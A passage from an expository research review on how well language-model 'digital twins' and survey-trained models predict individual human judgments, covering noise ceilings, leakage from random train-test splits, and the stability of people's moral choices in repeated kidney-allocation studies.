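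The exact split depends on the choice of items. The 49 items include opinions on policies, guesses about public opinion and responses to decision experiments, and there is no reason to expect someone who gives high answers to one kind to give high answers to another. On the ten items about whether people support a policy, the person signal rises to 18.9%, but the person-by-item signal is still about three times as large, at 55.7%. AI-conduct cases are all roughly about how acceptable something is, so general leniency could well play a larger role there than the 6.4% figure suggests.

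### How much of each part the twins capture

To test whether the twins predict deviations, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's human mean from both the people's answers and the twins' predictions. They then calculated the squared correlation between the two over all pairs of a person and an item:

*R*² = correlation(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)².

A model that always predicts the item mean scores zero on this measure because its deviations are all zero. Because of noise in the data, even a perfect model would reach only 61.2% on Twin-2K-500. The twins reached 5.3%. In the follow-up studies, the best version of the twins reached 4.4%.

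These two values are close, although the questions were old for one and mostly new for the other. The difference between 88% and 0.20 therefore seems to come mainly from the change of measure. From the start, the twins were poor at telling people apart, and a test on known people and new cases revealed this because the researchers looked at correlations within items.

Squaring makes small correlations look smaller. The twins' *R*² of 5.3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, and the highest possible correlation is √0.612 = 0.78. The twins therefore explain 9% of the variance that could be explained, but reach 29% of the highest possible correlation. Their predictions do capture some real differences between people. When Ahn's team randomly reassigned predictions among people in the same study, *R*² never rose above 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

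In a separate calculation for Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered about a third of the person signal (whether someone tends to give high or low answers) but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal (which items provoke an unusual reaction from that person). People's own earlier answers to the same items recovered 88% of the person signal and 58% of the person-by-item signal.

An earlier answer can't recover everything because it contains noise too. Apart from a small amount of noise that shifts all of a person's answers together, the item-specific part of one answer consists of 54.8 points of signal and 37.5 points of noise. The share of the signal that we should expect it to recover is

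54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) = 59%,

which is close to the observed 58%. This figure shows that people's reactions to particular items are far from random, so the twins' low score is not just a result of fickle participants. It isn't a realistic target for a new case, however, since no one has an earlier answer to it.

The twins recovered an estimated 9% of the person-by-item signal in the follow-up studies. This estimate assumes that answers in those studies are as stable as in Twin-2K-500. If only 40% of the variance were stable instead of 61.2%, the twins' 4.3 points would be 16% of the person-by-item signal, which is better but still a small part.

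### Missing information or poor use of it

The twins might do badly because the records don't contain what matters, or because the model doesn't use it. To get some idea of which, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns. They gave it the same records as the twins and trained it separately for each item to predict people's deviations. It learned from some participants' answers to the item and predicted those of the others.

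On Twin-2K-500, ridge regression achieved an *R*² of 15.4%, about three times the twins' 5.3%. In the follow-up studies it achieved 9.0%, about twice their 4.4%. So the records contain usable information that the twins did not turn into correct predictions. The comparison favors the regression, though, because it was trained on other people's answers to the item and the twins had none. The regression results therefore show how well a team could predict new people's answers to a known case, but not to a new case, where there are no answers to train on.

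The regression also leaves most of the stable signal unexplained. Peng and colleagues got a similar result with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained it on the full records and up to 650 people's answers to each outcome, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Squaring that gives about 8%, close to the 9.0% from ridge regression. Answers to nearly 500 questions about personality, intelligence and economic preferences seem to be of little use for predicting how someone will respond to a new study on, for instance, privacy, though a more flexible method might extract more from them.

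Relevance appears to matter more than quantity. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two groups of items in Twin-2K-500. On the ten items about people's own support for policies, person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variance in deviations, and the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of it, or about a quarter. On the 29 items unrelated to the policy task, most of them from decision experiments, the signal made up 49.7% of the variance, and the twins recovered 0.4 points, or less than a hundredth of the signal.

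This is probably because the records include party and ideology, which are closely related to views on policy. GPT-3's predictions for ANES, a survey of American voters, show a similar pattern, with an *R*² of 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but only 0.05% for patriotism. Ahn and colleagues caution that comparing the two groups of items doesn't show whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it. A political topic also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since the follow-up studies found lower correlations in the political domain than elsewhere.

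Zhang and Ma varied the information they used to predict people's answers to a personality test. Using only the most relevant information about a person worked nearly as well as using everything, and occasionally better, while demographics alone did much worse. This is another reason to start a panel on AI conduct with a varied set of AI-conduct cases. But none of these studies tested that, and a case that differs in kind from the initial set could still turn out like the 29 items.

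Training the model further on human answers, known as fine-tuning, reduced the recovered person-by-item signal both times it was tried in these datasets. For the follow-up studies, Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers in Twin-2K-500, and the signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points. For Twin-2K-500 itself, Toubia's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants, and the signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

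In the follow-up studies, fine-tuning nonetheless raised the spread of the twins' answers to an item from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the twins who disagreed with each other were largely not the ones whose human counterparts disagreed. A tester who checked only the spread would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had fixed the lack of individuation.

This result doesn't rule out fine-tuning. Some of the loss may come from a training run that damaged the model in general, since the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was also worse at following instructions and its average answers were 20.3 points from people's on a 100-point scale, instead of 8.6. Fine-tuning helped Park and colleagues, who trained their model on other people's answers to the same questions used in the test, whereas Peng's team trained on old questions and tested on new ones. Ahn's team found a similar difference between familiar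 and unfamiliar studies in SocSci210, a large collection of experiments.

### When predicting the average is enough

In the follow-up studies, the item mean scored 76.9 out of 100 and the twins scored 75.8, which counts against the claim that a twin can stand in for an individual. But the item mean is a somewhat unfair baseline, since nobody has it for a new case. The twins came within about a point of it without any human answers to the item, which is a respectable result for someone who wants to forecast the average verdict on a new case.

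Their averages were informative too. Over 133 items, the correlation between the twins' average answer and people's was 0.77. Peng and colleagues also expressed the size of the error as a number of respondents. The twins' average differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, the average of *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, so the two are equal when

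*n* = 1 / 0.352² ≈ 8.

The researchers round the error slightly and get 10 people. Even 8 is a little high, because the calculation uses the square of the average error, which can never exceed the average of the squared errors.

A developer with a million cases would need eight million human judgments, eight per case, to match the twins. However, the twins' errors are not independent. When different people judge different cases, their sampling errors tend to cancel out over many cases. But if the twins are too favorable toward technology, they will probably be wrong in the same direction on many AI-conduct cases. A developer could estimate that bias by having people judge a random sample of the cases, and could then correct for it if it is about the same across cases.

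The twins are weak at telling people apart, but XGBoost still needed about 180 people's answers to an outcome to match the twins' correlation, and about 75 to match their accuracy. For a new case, collecting those answers would mean running a survey first.

Several uses of simulated panelists require only the item mean, not a model of Ben in particular. A developer might want to estimate how acceptable people find a kind of reply on average, rank new cases from most to least acceptable, or find cases whose average verdict is uncertain so that a real panel can judge them. Since personal information added so little to accuracy, asking the model what people in general would say might work nearly as well.

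To find out whether the public is divided over a case, a developer also needs the twins' answers to vary as much as people's do. Before fine-tuning, the twins' answers to an item typically had less than two thirds of the human spread, so they would make people seem more united than they are. To predict how the verdict would change with different panelists, or to let a twin vote in Ben's place, the developer also needs to know how each person's answer differs from the average.

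## Models trained on human answers: new people against new studies

Most of the twins had no human answers to the questions they were predicting. One remedy is to train a model on other people's answers, which several groups have done on a very large scale. Training may help because the model learns how people think in general, which should be useful for any case, or because it learns how people answered particular questions, which is useful only if those questions come up again. Testing the model on new questions can separate these two effects, provided the questions really are new, but testing it on new people can't, because the questions stay the same.

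### Gaps, missing years and questions never asked

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They reduced the answers to each question to two options, such as agree and disagree. Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, turns the wording of each question into numbers, which a trained layer condenses to a list of 50. The model also learns 50 numbers for each respondent and 50 for each survey year, adjusting them from random starting values until its predictions fit the data. Another network combines the three lists into a probability that the person would agree with the question in that year.

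Kim and Lee divided the data into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. They did this three times, and each time the parts consisted of something different:

| What the researchers removed | Person | Question | AUC | Overall results within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | known | known | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | known | known from other years | 0.862 | 73.6% |
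| All answers to a question in every year | known | new | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen "agree" answer as more likely to be "agree" than a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how often the predicted share of people who agreed was within 5 percentage points of the real share. (For the second row, Kim and Lee also give an AUC of 0.829 in a comparison with other methods.)

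The first two rows belong in the top left cell of the grid. When a year is missing, none of that year's respondents answered the question in training, but people from other years did. The third row belongs in the cell for a standing panel and a new case, where the model does much worse. Its performance drops most on the overall result, which a developer would probably want first. Only 34.3% of its predictions for new questions came within 10 points.

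The other two cells are empty. The model couldn't predict a new person's answers, because it derives each respondent's 50 numbers from that person's own answers.

AUC also pools all the questions, so a model can do well by giving higher probabilities to statements that most people agree with. Kim and Lee measured this effect for the missing years by shuffling the respondents' numbers, so that the model predicted each answer using the wrong person's number. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, so about three fifths of the model's advantage over guessing remained without any correct information about the person.

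On the 2018 survey, the trained model got 78.7% of answers right when it had learned from other people's answers to the same question, and 67.2% when it hadn't. GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey and received only a person's demographics and ten of their other answers, got 70.3% right in both cases. Compared with GPT-4o, training raised accuracy by about 8 points on familiar questions but didn't raise it on new ones. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because Kim and Lee gave it the ten answers that correlate most with the target question, and nobody could pick those ten for a question that people haven't answered yet.

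Scores on familiar questions are also a poor guide to which language model to use. Matrix factorization, a standard method that ignores the wording of questions, had an AUC of 0.856 for single missing answers, almost as good as the best language model. On new questions the choice of model made a large difference, with RoBERTa-large scoring 0.573, GPT-J 0.661 and Alpaca 0.701. All three are old, and a current model would presumably do better.

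### How random splits leak

Even 0.701 may be too high an estimate for a question on a new topic. Kim and Lee removed questions at random, and the GSS contains many that resemble each other. For example, it has included one question on whether homosexual couples have the right to marry and another on whether they *should* have that right. If one is in the test and the other is in training, the model is tested on a question that differs by only one word from one it was trained on.

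This is leakage, which means the training data contain information about the test answers that wouldn't be available in real use. Near-duplicates are one source. Another is batteries, the series of questions that surveys often ask about one subject, such as climate change and what the government should do about it. Someone's answers to four questions in a battery reveal a lot about their answer to the fifth.

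A random split is almost certain to cause this. Suppose a researcher puts each case in the test with a probability of 10%. If a test case has one near-duplicate, the duplicate is in training 90% of the time. If it belongs to a battery of five, the probability that at least one of the other four is in training is

1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%.

Near-duplicate cases can raise the score a lot. A person's answer to a near-duplicate is much like an earlier answer to the same question, which predicts their reaction far better than the twins did. A model that only copied Ben's answer to the most similar old case could look like an excellent simulation of Ben, but it would fail on cases with no close match.

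The same person can also appear in both the training and test data. If Ben judged 20 cases and one of his judgments is in the test, about 17 of the other 19 will be in training. This is harmless if the model will be used for a panel that includes Ben, but it is leakage if someone uses the score to claim that the model works for people outside the panel. Orlikowski and colleagues exposed this mistake by testing on unfamiliar annotators.

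The remedy is to group the cases first and then assign whole groups to training or test. A debt, a gambling loss and a secret bank account that a user wants to hide from their spouse would all go on the same side. If the researcher reserves 20% of the groups and also 20% of the people, and the groups are of equal size, the grid divides as follows:

| | Training topics | Reserved topics |
|---|---|---|
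| Training people | 64% | 16% |
| Reserved people | 16% | 4% |

The researcher trains the model only on the 64% and scores it separately on each of the other blocks. To test gap filling as well, the researcher hides some single answers within the 64%. Holding out the other blocks removes more than a third of the data from training, but the researcher can repeat the procedure with other groups and people held out.

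As a similar check, Kim and Lee removed whole modules, the thematic blocks in which the GSS asks its questions, from particular years. The share of overall results within 5 points hardly changed, at 72.8%, although the correlation between predicted and real results fell from above 0.98 to 0.937. But the model still had the same questions from other years, so the check supports the reconstruction of missing years but doesn't show how much of the 0.701 came from related questions. Kim and Lee warn that this figure applies to questions related to ones the GSS has asked, not to entirely new subjects.

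They removed whole modules because survey designers tend to add and drop questions in modules. A developer can reason in the same way. If most future cases will be variants of cases the panel has already judged, a random split gives a fair estimate. If some will involve a kind of AI agent that didn't exist when the panel met, the developer needs to test on a left-out subject that is comparably new.

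### New wording in a familiar survey

Removing questions with the same wording is a weaker precaution than removing a whole subject or survey. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. Imam trained a language model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result is for a group, such as an age band within a country, so the model doesn't simulate individual panelists. It normally receives the country's overall result as part of its input and predicts how the group will differ from it. A case that nobody has judged would have no overall result to provide.

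The test included 278 questions whose wording never appeared in training. The average distance between the language model's predicted answer shares and the real ones was 0.0449. Using the overall national result as the prediction for every group gave a distance of 0.0556. A statistical model that adjusted the national result for each group's usual departure from it reached 0.0509, so the language model's error was 12% lower than the statistical model's.

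Nearly all of these questions came from survey families that the model had seen in training. Outside its main families, the model's adjustments made the predictions worse than the unadjusted national result:

| Survey | National result | Imam's model |
|---|---|---|
| Migration attitudes | 0.0422 | 0.0508 |
| Social attitudes | 0.0795 | 0.0815 |
| Transit passengers | 0.0573 | 0.0607 |
| Travel | 0.101 | 0.108 |

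The difference for the travel surveys could be due to chance. The migration study is the most instructive because it is also included in the 278 questions, where it makes up only about 3% of the groups' results, so the successful average hides its failure.

General-purpose models did better than Imam's model on new questions. On a sample of 1,000 results, Claude Opus 5 had a distance of 0.0369 and Opus 5.5 had 0.0331, while Imam's model had 0.0468, about 40% more than Opus 5.5. On opinion surveys from the training families, the three were nearly tied. Claude may have seen some of the published results in training, which could explain part of its lead. Still, these results give little evidence that training a small model on millions of survey results teaches it something about people that a much larger general-purpose model lacks.

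Imam founded the company that sells a simulation platform based on the model, and has released neither the model nor its training data, so others can't check these figures. But he reported the unfavorable results himself. His system can use real answers to half of a new survey's questions to determine whether to apply the model's adjustments to the other half. With an earlier version of the model, this reduced the distance on the transit survey from 0.0624 to 0.0513, mostly by leaving out the model's adjustments. Similarly, a developer with a new family of AI-conduct cases could ask the panel to judge some of them, and use simulations for the rest only if they beat a simple baseline.

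### 170 familiar studies and 40 new ones

SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with over 400,000 participants, allows tests at the individual level. Akaash Kolluri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, on 170 studies and held out the other 40. Each study had its own participants, so the held-out studies test the model on new people and new items at once.

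Ahn and colleagues compared two versions of this model, called Socrates, with GPT-4o-mini, which had no training on any of the studies. One version learned to reproduce the recorded answers. The other went through preference optimization, which trains a model to favor some answers over others. The scores are the same *R*² for individual deviations as for the twins:

| Model | 170 training studies | 40 held-out studies |
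|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, preference optimization | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On the familiar studies, the first version explains twice as much as the second and five times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so someone who looked only at those results would choose it. But it is the worst of the three on new studies. The first column may also include answers that the model saw in training, so it isn't a reliable test on new people either.

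The best result on new studies, 1.83%, corresponds to a correlation of only √0.0183 = 0.14 and is about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model. Kolluri's group started from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. We also don't know how much of the remaining 98% is noise, because the participants didn't answer twice. But the item mean was again more accurate than the better version of Socrates (73.3 against 71.4 out of 100).

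Imam reports a more encouraging result from Kolluri's group, whose training brought the predicted distributions of answers on unseen studies 26% closer to the real ones than the untrained model's predictions were. Both findings can be true, because training may have taught the model how answers to social science questions tend to be distributed without teaching it which participants give which answers. A developer who needs only the shares for and against could benefit from such training, unless the starting model is already better at predicting them.

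### New participants who soon become familiar

Centaur looks like an exception, since training helped it about as much on new experiments as on new participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. In many of the experiments, people repeatedly make the same kind of choice, for example between two slot machines whose payouts they have to learn.

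Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments absent from training. One was a familiar learning task with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. Another added a third option to a familiar two-option choice. A third used logical reasoning problems based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They had excluded logical reasoning from the training data.

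The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. A score *s* can be converted into a typical probability, *e*^(−*s*), shown here in brackets:

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
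| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Training improved the score by 0.14 for new participants and by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 for the new experiments. This is good evidence that a model can learn something from human choices that is useful beyond the experiments it was trained on.

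But the first two new experiments closely resemble old ones, and a split by topic would put them in the same groups as those. The third differs more, but Llama may be too weak a baseline there. LSAT questions have five options, and if participants simply chose among them, giving each option the same probability would have scored ln 5 = 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

More importantly for simulated panelists, Centaur's input for each prediction includes everything the participant has done so far in the session. The model therefore lacks data on a held-out participant only on the first trial. By the fiftieth, it has 49 of their choices, all of the same kind.

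Much of Centaur's success seems to depend on seeing a participant's earlier choices. *Centaur*, the 2024 preprint by Binz, Akata and colleagues, estimates the noise ceiling, the best score that people's inconsistency should permit, for the two experiments that allowed it. With the participant's history, Centaur did much better than this ceiling because it could pick up patterns across a person's choices that the standard estimate ignores. When it had to predict each choice separately, it got only about halfway to the ceiling and did no better than the specialized cognitive models.

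Centaur's results suggest that a panelist's first answers to a new kind of case could be very useful for predicting their next ones. They provide much less evidence about predicting the first answer. The training data don't include personal details such as age or personality, so the results can't show whether describing a person would improve predictions.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six further new experiments, one of them about moral decisions. They report that it predicted people well in all six, while smaller and untrained models did so less consistently. But the published scores for the moral experiment measure only average fit, so a model can score well by learning what most people find acceptable.

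In the preprint, Binz and colleagues gave a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same training as Centaur. It did nearly as well as Centaur close to the training data but was less reliable on new experiments, which fits Kim and Lee's comparison of language models. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that larger models predict most behavior better, but not some human biases such as risk aversion. On those tasks, even trained models showed no noticeable improvement between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

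Critics have also questioned what Centaur's scores mean. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that interpreting a fine-tuned model's results requires carefully examining its training data. Part of the debate is about whether a model that predicts human choices also resembles the human mind. A developer who only wants accurate predictions can leave that question open, but the training data still matters, because a good score on new experiments is weaker evidence when they closely resemble the ones the model was trained on.

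### What a test on new people establishes

Tests on new people are still useful because they show whether a model has learned how people's characteristics relate to their answers, instead of memorizing individuals. They also show how many panelists need to judge a known case before a model can predict the other panelists' judgments, as with Park and colleagues' decision trees.

The result depends heavily on how the new person is described. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which did well, used interviews and many survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had only eleven facts about each of 263 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education, position and how much their organization had recently changed. They trained a regression on 163 employees and used it to predict how the other 100 had answered 68 questions about work. The regression improved on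 the answer frequencies of other respondents by just 1.0%. Fourteen language models designed to give probabilities instead of text did worse than those frequencies.

If a model can't tell new people apart on cases that hundreds of others have judged, it is unlikely to do so on a new case with no judgments, unless the training itself damaged the model, as may have happened with the fine-tuned twins. A success is weaker evidence about new cases, because it may come entirely from other people's answers, which a new case doesn't have. It would therefore be reasonable to run the cheaper test on new people first, and drop any description of panelists that adds nothing there, before paying for judgments of a new family of cases.

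## Repeated kidney-allocation judgments and the stability of moral answers

In most of the retests so far, people answered the same question twice, and few of the questions were hard moral choices. With only two answers, we can't tell whether someone who switched was wavering or had changed their mind. In two studies of kidney allocation, participants read descriptions of two patients who both needed a transplant and chose which should get the only available kidney. They saw some of the pairs many times.

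### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 decisions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize.

The study had two versions, which excluded people who gave fewer than half of the requested answers. This left 19 participants in the first version and 52 in the second. In the second version, patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Each of the six pairs of patients appeared twice per session, so a participant could judge it up to 20 times.

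A participant's stability on a pair of patients is the share of times they chose whichever patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%.

The researchers designed three pairs of patients to be easy and three to be hard. In the second hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. The other would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but is obese and has waited three years.

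| Pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First hard pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second hard pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third hard pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard pairs, people went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on average, but individuals differed widely. On the first hard pair, 20 people chose the same patient every time, while nine chose their usual patient less than 70% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people were fully consistent on all six pairs.

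Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the second hard pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips can account for only a few of the departures. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, since one of the easy pairs also differed in all five features.

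The stability of an answer seems to depend on how close the decision is for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and added the weights up to a priority score for each patient. The further apart the two scores were on a hard pair, the more stable the participant was (a correlation of 0.43). The analysis is slightly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights, but the second study avoided this problem and found the same pattern.

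### A larger study with eight features

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Their results come from the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five. The people who stayed may be more conscientious than those who left, so an ordinary panel's answers could be less stable.

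The patients now had eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and they differed in how much the features conflicted. In one of the easiest, one patient would gain 15 years instead of 10 but was worse on the other seven features. In a harder pair, one patient had three children and a normal weight, the other had no criminal record and didn't drink, and the remaining features were equal. In the two pairs with the most conflict, four features favored each patient.

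On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the features conflicted more. People who considered many features also wavered more than people who relied on a few.

Even these figures are probably a little low, because the researchers identified each person's usual choice from the same answers they used to measure stability. Someone who chose by coin flip six times, twice in each of three sessions, would have an average stability of 66% instead of 50%.

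### Noise and change in one person

Noise moves a person's answers back and forth around a fixed tendency. Change moves the tendency itself, or the weights that the person gives to different features. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, express the difference in two short equations:

noise: answer now = fixed tendency + passing influences

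change: answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the first, a bad mood or a news story affects one answer and then wears off, whereas in the second it changes the starting point for every later answer.

Three answers from each person are enough to test whether differences between answers are noise or real changes of mind. The test uses only people whose first two answers differ. If there is only noise, their third answer is as likely to match the first as the second, because A-B-A is exactly as likely as B-A-A (both contain two As and one B), and B-A-B is exactly as likely as A-B-B. If people have really changed their minds, the third answer will usually match the second.

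Moral cases provide more evidence, because a changed weight should affect other cases too. Suppose Ben attends five sessions and judges patients by only two features, the years of life they would gain and the number of children they have. We can describe his weights by how many years one child counts for. In each session, he judges two pairs of patients. In the first pair, one patient would gain 5 more years and the other has two more children. In the second, one would gain 10 more years and the other has three more children. The table shows two possible histories.

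| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise:** years per child | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 years or two children | years | children | years | years | children |
| 10 years or three children | years | years | years | years | years |
| **Change:** years per child | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 years or two children | years | years | children | children | children |
| 10 years or three children | years | years | years | children | children |

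In the first history, two children count for 4.8 years, which is so close to 5 that a passing influence can change Ben's decision. Three children count for 7.2 years, well short of 10, and his answer on the second pair never changes. In the second history, the value of two children rises from 3 years to 7, and the value of three rises from 4.5 years to 10.5.

Ben's stability on the first pair is 60% in both histories, so stability alone doesn't distinguish them. The order of his answers helps only a little. Three answers of one kind and two of the other can come in ten orders, two of which contain a single switch, so noise would produce a single switch 20% of the time, as in the second history.

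The second pair is more informative because Ben's choice wasn't close at first. A model of Ben that learned his weights from the first two sessions would keep predicting "years" for that pair. Its predictions would all be right if his answers were only noisy, but wrong in sessions 4 and 5 if his weights had changed. Testing a model on later sessions can therefore reveal change that repeated answers to one case cannot.

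### How much of the instability is change

Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients in the second version. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on answers generated by a fixed rule. Those models agreed on only 88.6% of the pairs because a session's 60 decisions are too few to determine the rule exactly.

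The researchers take the difference between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But noise would have a similar effect. If a person's weights never change but the person sometimes answers against them, the weights a model learns from 60 of their answers will still vary between sessions. A fairer comparison would use a fixed rule with as much noise as people show on the repeated pairs.

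Each person's model learned from all of their sessions, so it was more precise than a model of a single session. This precision raises the agreement between different people's models, so it would also be wrong to conclude that people are barely more like themselves than like strangers.

Keswani and colleagues report two results that noise around a fixed tendency would not produce. First, models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation is weak (−0.12). For the second result, the researchers divided participants into four groups by whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. They then trained a small neural network on one session from one person and tested it on that person's later sessions.

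According to the published regression (taking its logarithms as natural ones), the networks' errors after training on the first session were roughly as follows:

| Participants | Error 10 decisions later | Error 240 decisions later |
|---|---|---|
| Stable in answers and models (147 people) | 15% | 17% |
| Unstable in both (153 people) | 27% | 31% |

For the least stable people, the networks' performance fell by about 4 points over about a week, but it was already 12 points lower than for the other group at the start. When Keswani and colleagues trained on a random 80% of a person's answers from all sessions, the gap between the two groups was 16 points, and old data can't explain that gap. So over a period this short, noise seems to be a bigger problem for a simulated panelist than change. Part of the gap may also exist because the least stable people weigh more features, which makes their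 decisions harder to learn.

The study also reports that the feature weights of the least stable group shifted more and more over the sessions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure adds up all the shifts since the first session and would rise even if the weights only fluctuated around fixed values.

Some people also change their answers to classic moral dilemmas. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six situations in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and answered again about a week later. On average, 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average move was 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the midpoint.

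After another week, 241 of them answered a third time. Those who had switched sides the first time had about five times the odds of switching again as other people had of switching, which would not be expected if the first changes had been lasting. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for just under a fifth of the switches.

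Kiley and Vaisey similarly found that most of the apparent change between waves in answers to 183 General Social Survey questions did not persist. Lasting change may be more common over longer periods, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence of it after major life transitions.

### A ceiling for each kind of case

With two waves, Park and colleagues could only give a range for the highest accuracy a model can reach. The kidney studies come close to measuring this ceiling, because it equals the stability of people's answers if those answers change only through noise. In Boerstler and colleagues' second version, the ceiling was 86% to 88% on the hard pairs and over 99% on most of the easy ones.

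To compare this with the retest agreement of 88.4% on two-option GSS questions, we can convert it with the same formula as before, *s*² + (1 − *s*)², where *s* is a person's stability. If stability has an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *d* across people, the average retest agreement is

1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*) + 2*d*².

For the second hard pair, this is 1 − 2 × 0.864 × 0.136 + 2 × 0.144² = 81%. All three hard pairs are at roughly 80%, and the easy ones are at 98% or more. The GSS figure is too high for the hard pairs and too low for the easy ones.

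Using the 88.4% retest agreement for both hard and easy pairs would understate a simulated panelist's normalized accuracy on the hard ones and overstate it on the easy ones. Suppose the panelist is right 80% of the time on hard pairs and 95% of the time on easy ones. Dividing by 88.4% would give normalized accuracies of 90% and 107%, while dividing by each kind of pair's own retest agreement would give about 100% and 96%. The tester would look for faults in the panelist's answers on hard pairs, when the shortfall is on the easy ones.

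The hard pairs have a lower ceiling than the easy pairs but leave a simulated panelist far more room to improve on predicting the most common answer for everyone. On the easy pairs, that baseline is right more than 99% of the time, so knowing the individual adds almost nothing. On the hard pairs, it is right only 53% to 72% of the time, which leaves 16 to 34 points to gain.

People's answers are not unstable simply because a question is moral. The average retest correlation in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas was 0.66, which is within the range others have found for general moral statements. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two questionnaires of such statements and found them about equally stable. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes were more stable when they were more strongly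 based on morality. Someone who sees good reasons on both sides of the hidden-debt case may change their verdict more often than someone with a firm principle about deception.

That makes it hard to guess the ceiling for a new set of AI-conduct cases, so testers should measure it by giving the panel some cases several times. They also need to make the repeats hard to recognize. They can easily reorder a list of features, but a story about a debt needs different names and incidental details, and they would have to check that these changes don't affect the verdict.

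Inconsistency can also affect the average verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of human ratings used in AI alignment research. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If these raters had only added random errors in both directions, we would expect a smaller effect. But removing them also changes who is on the panel, and inconsistent raters may have different values from the rest.

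A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that a question measures what the researchers intended, either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater could be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

### Which answer should the model predict?

If Ben gives different answers in different sessions, it isn't obvious which one a simulation of him should match. Keswani and colleagues raise this as a question about what an AI system should be aligned with, but the choice also affects how a simulated panelist scores. On Ben's first pair, his first answer is "years" and his latest is "children" in both histories, but his most frequent answer is "years" under noise and "children" under change.

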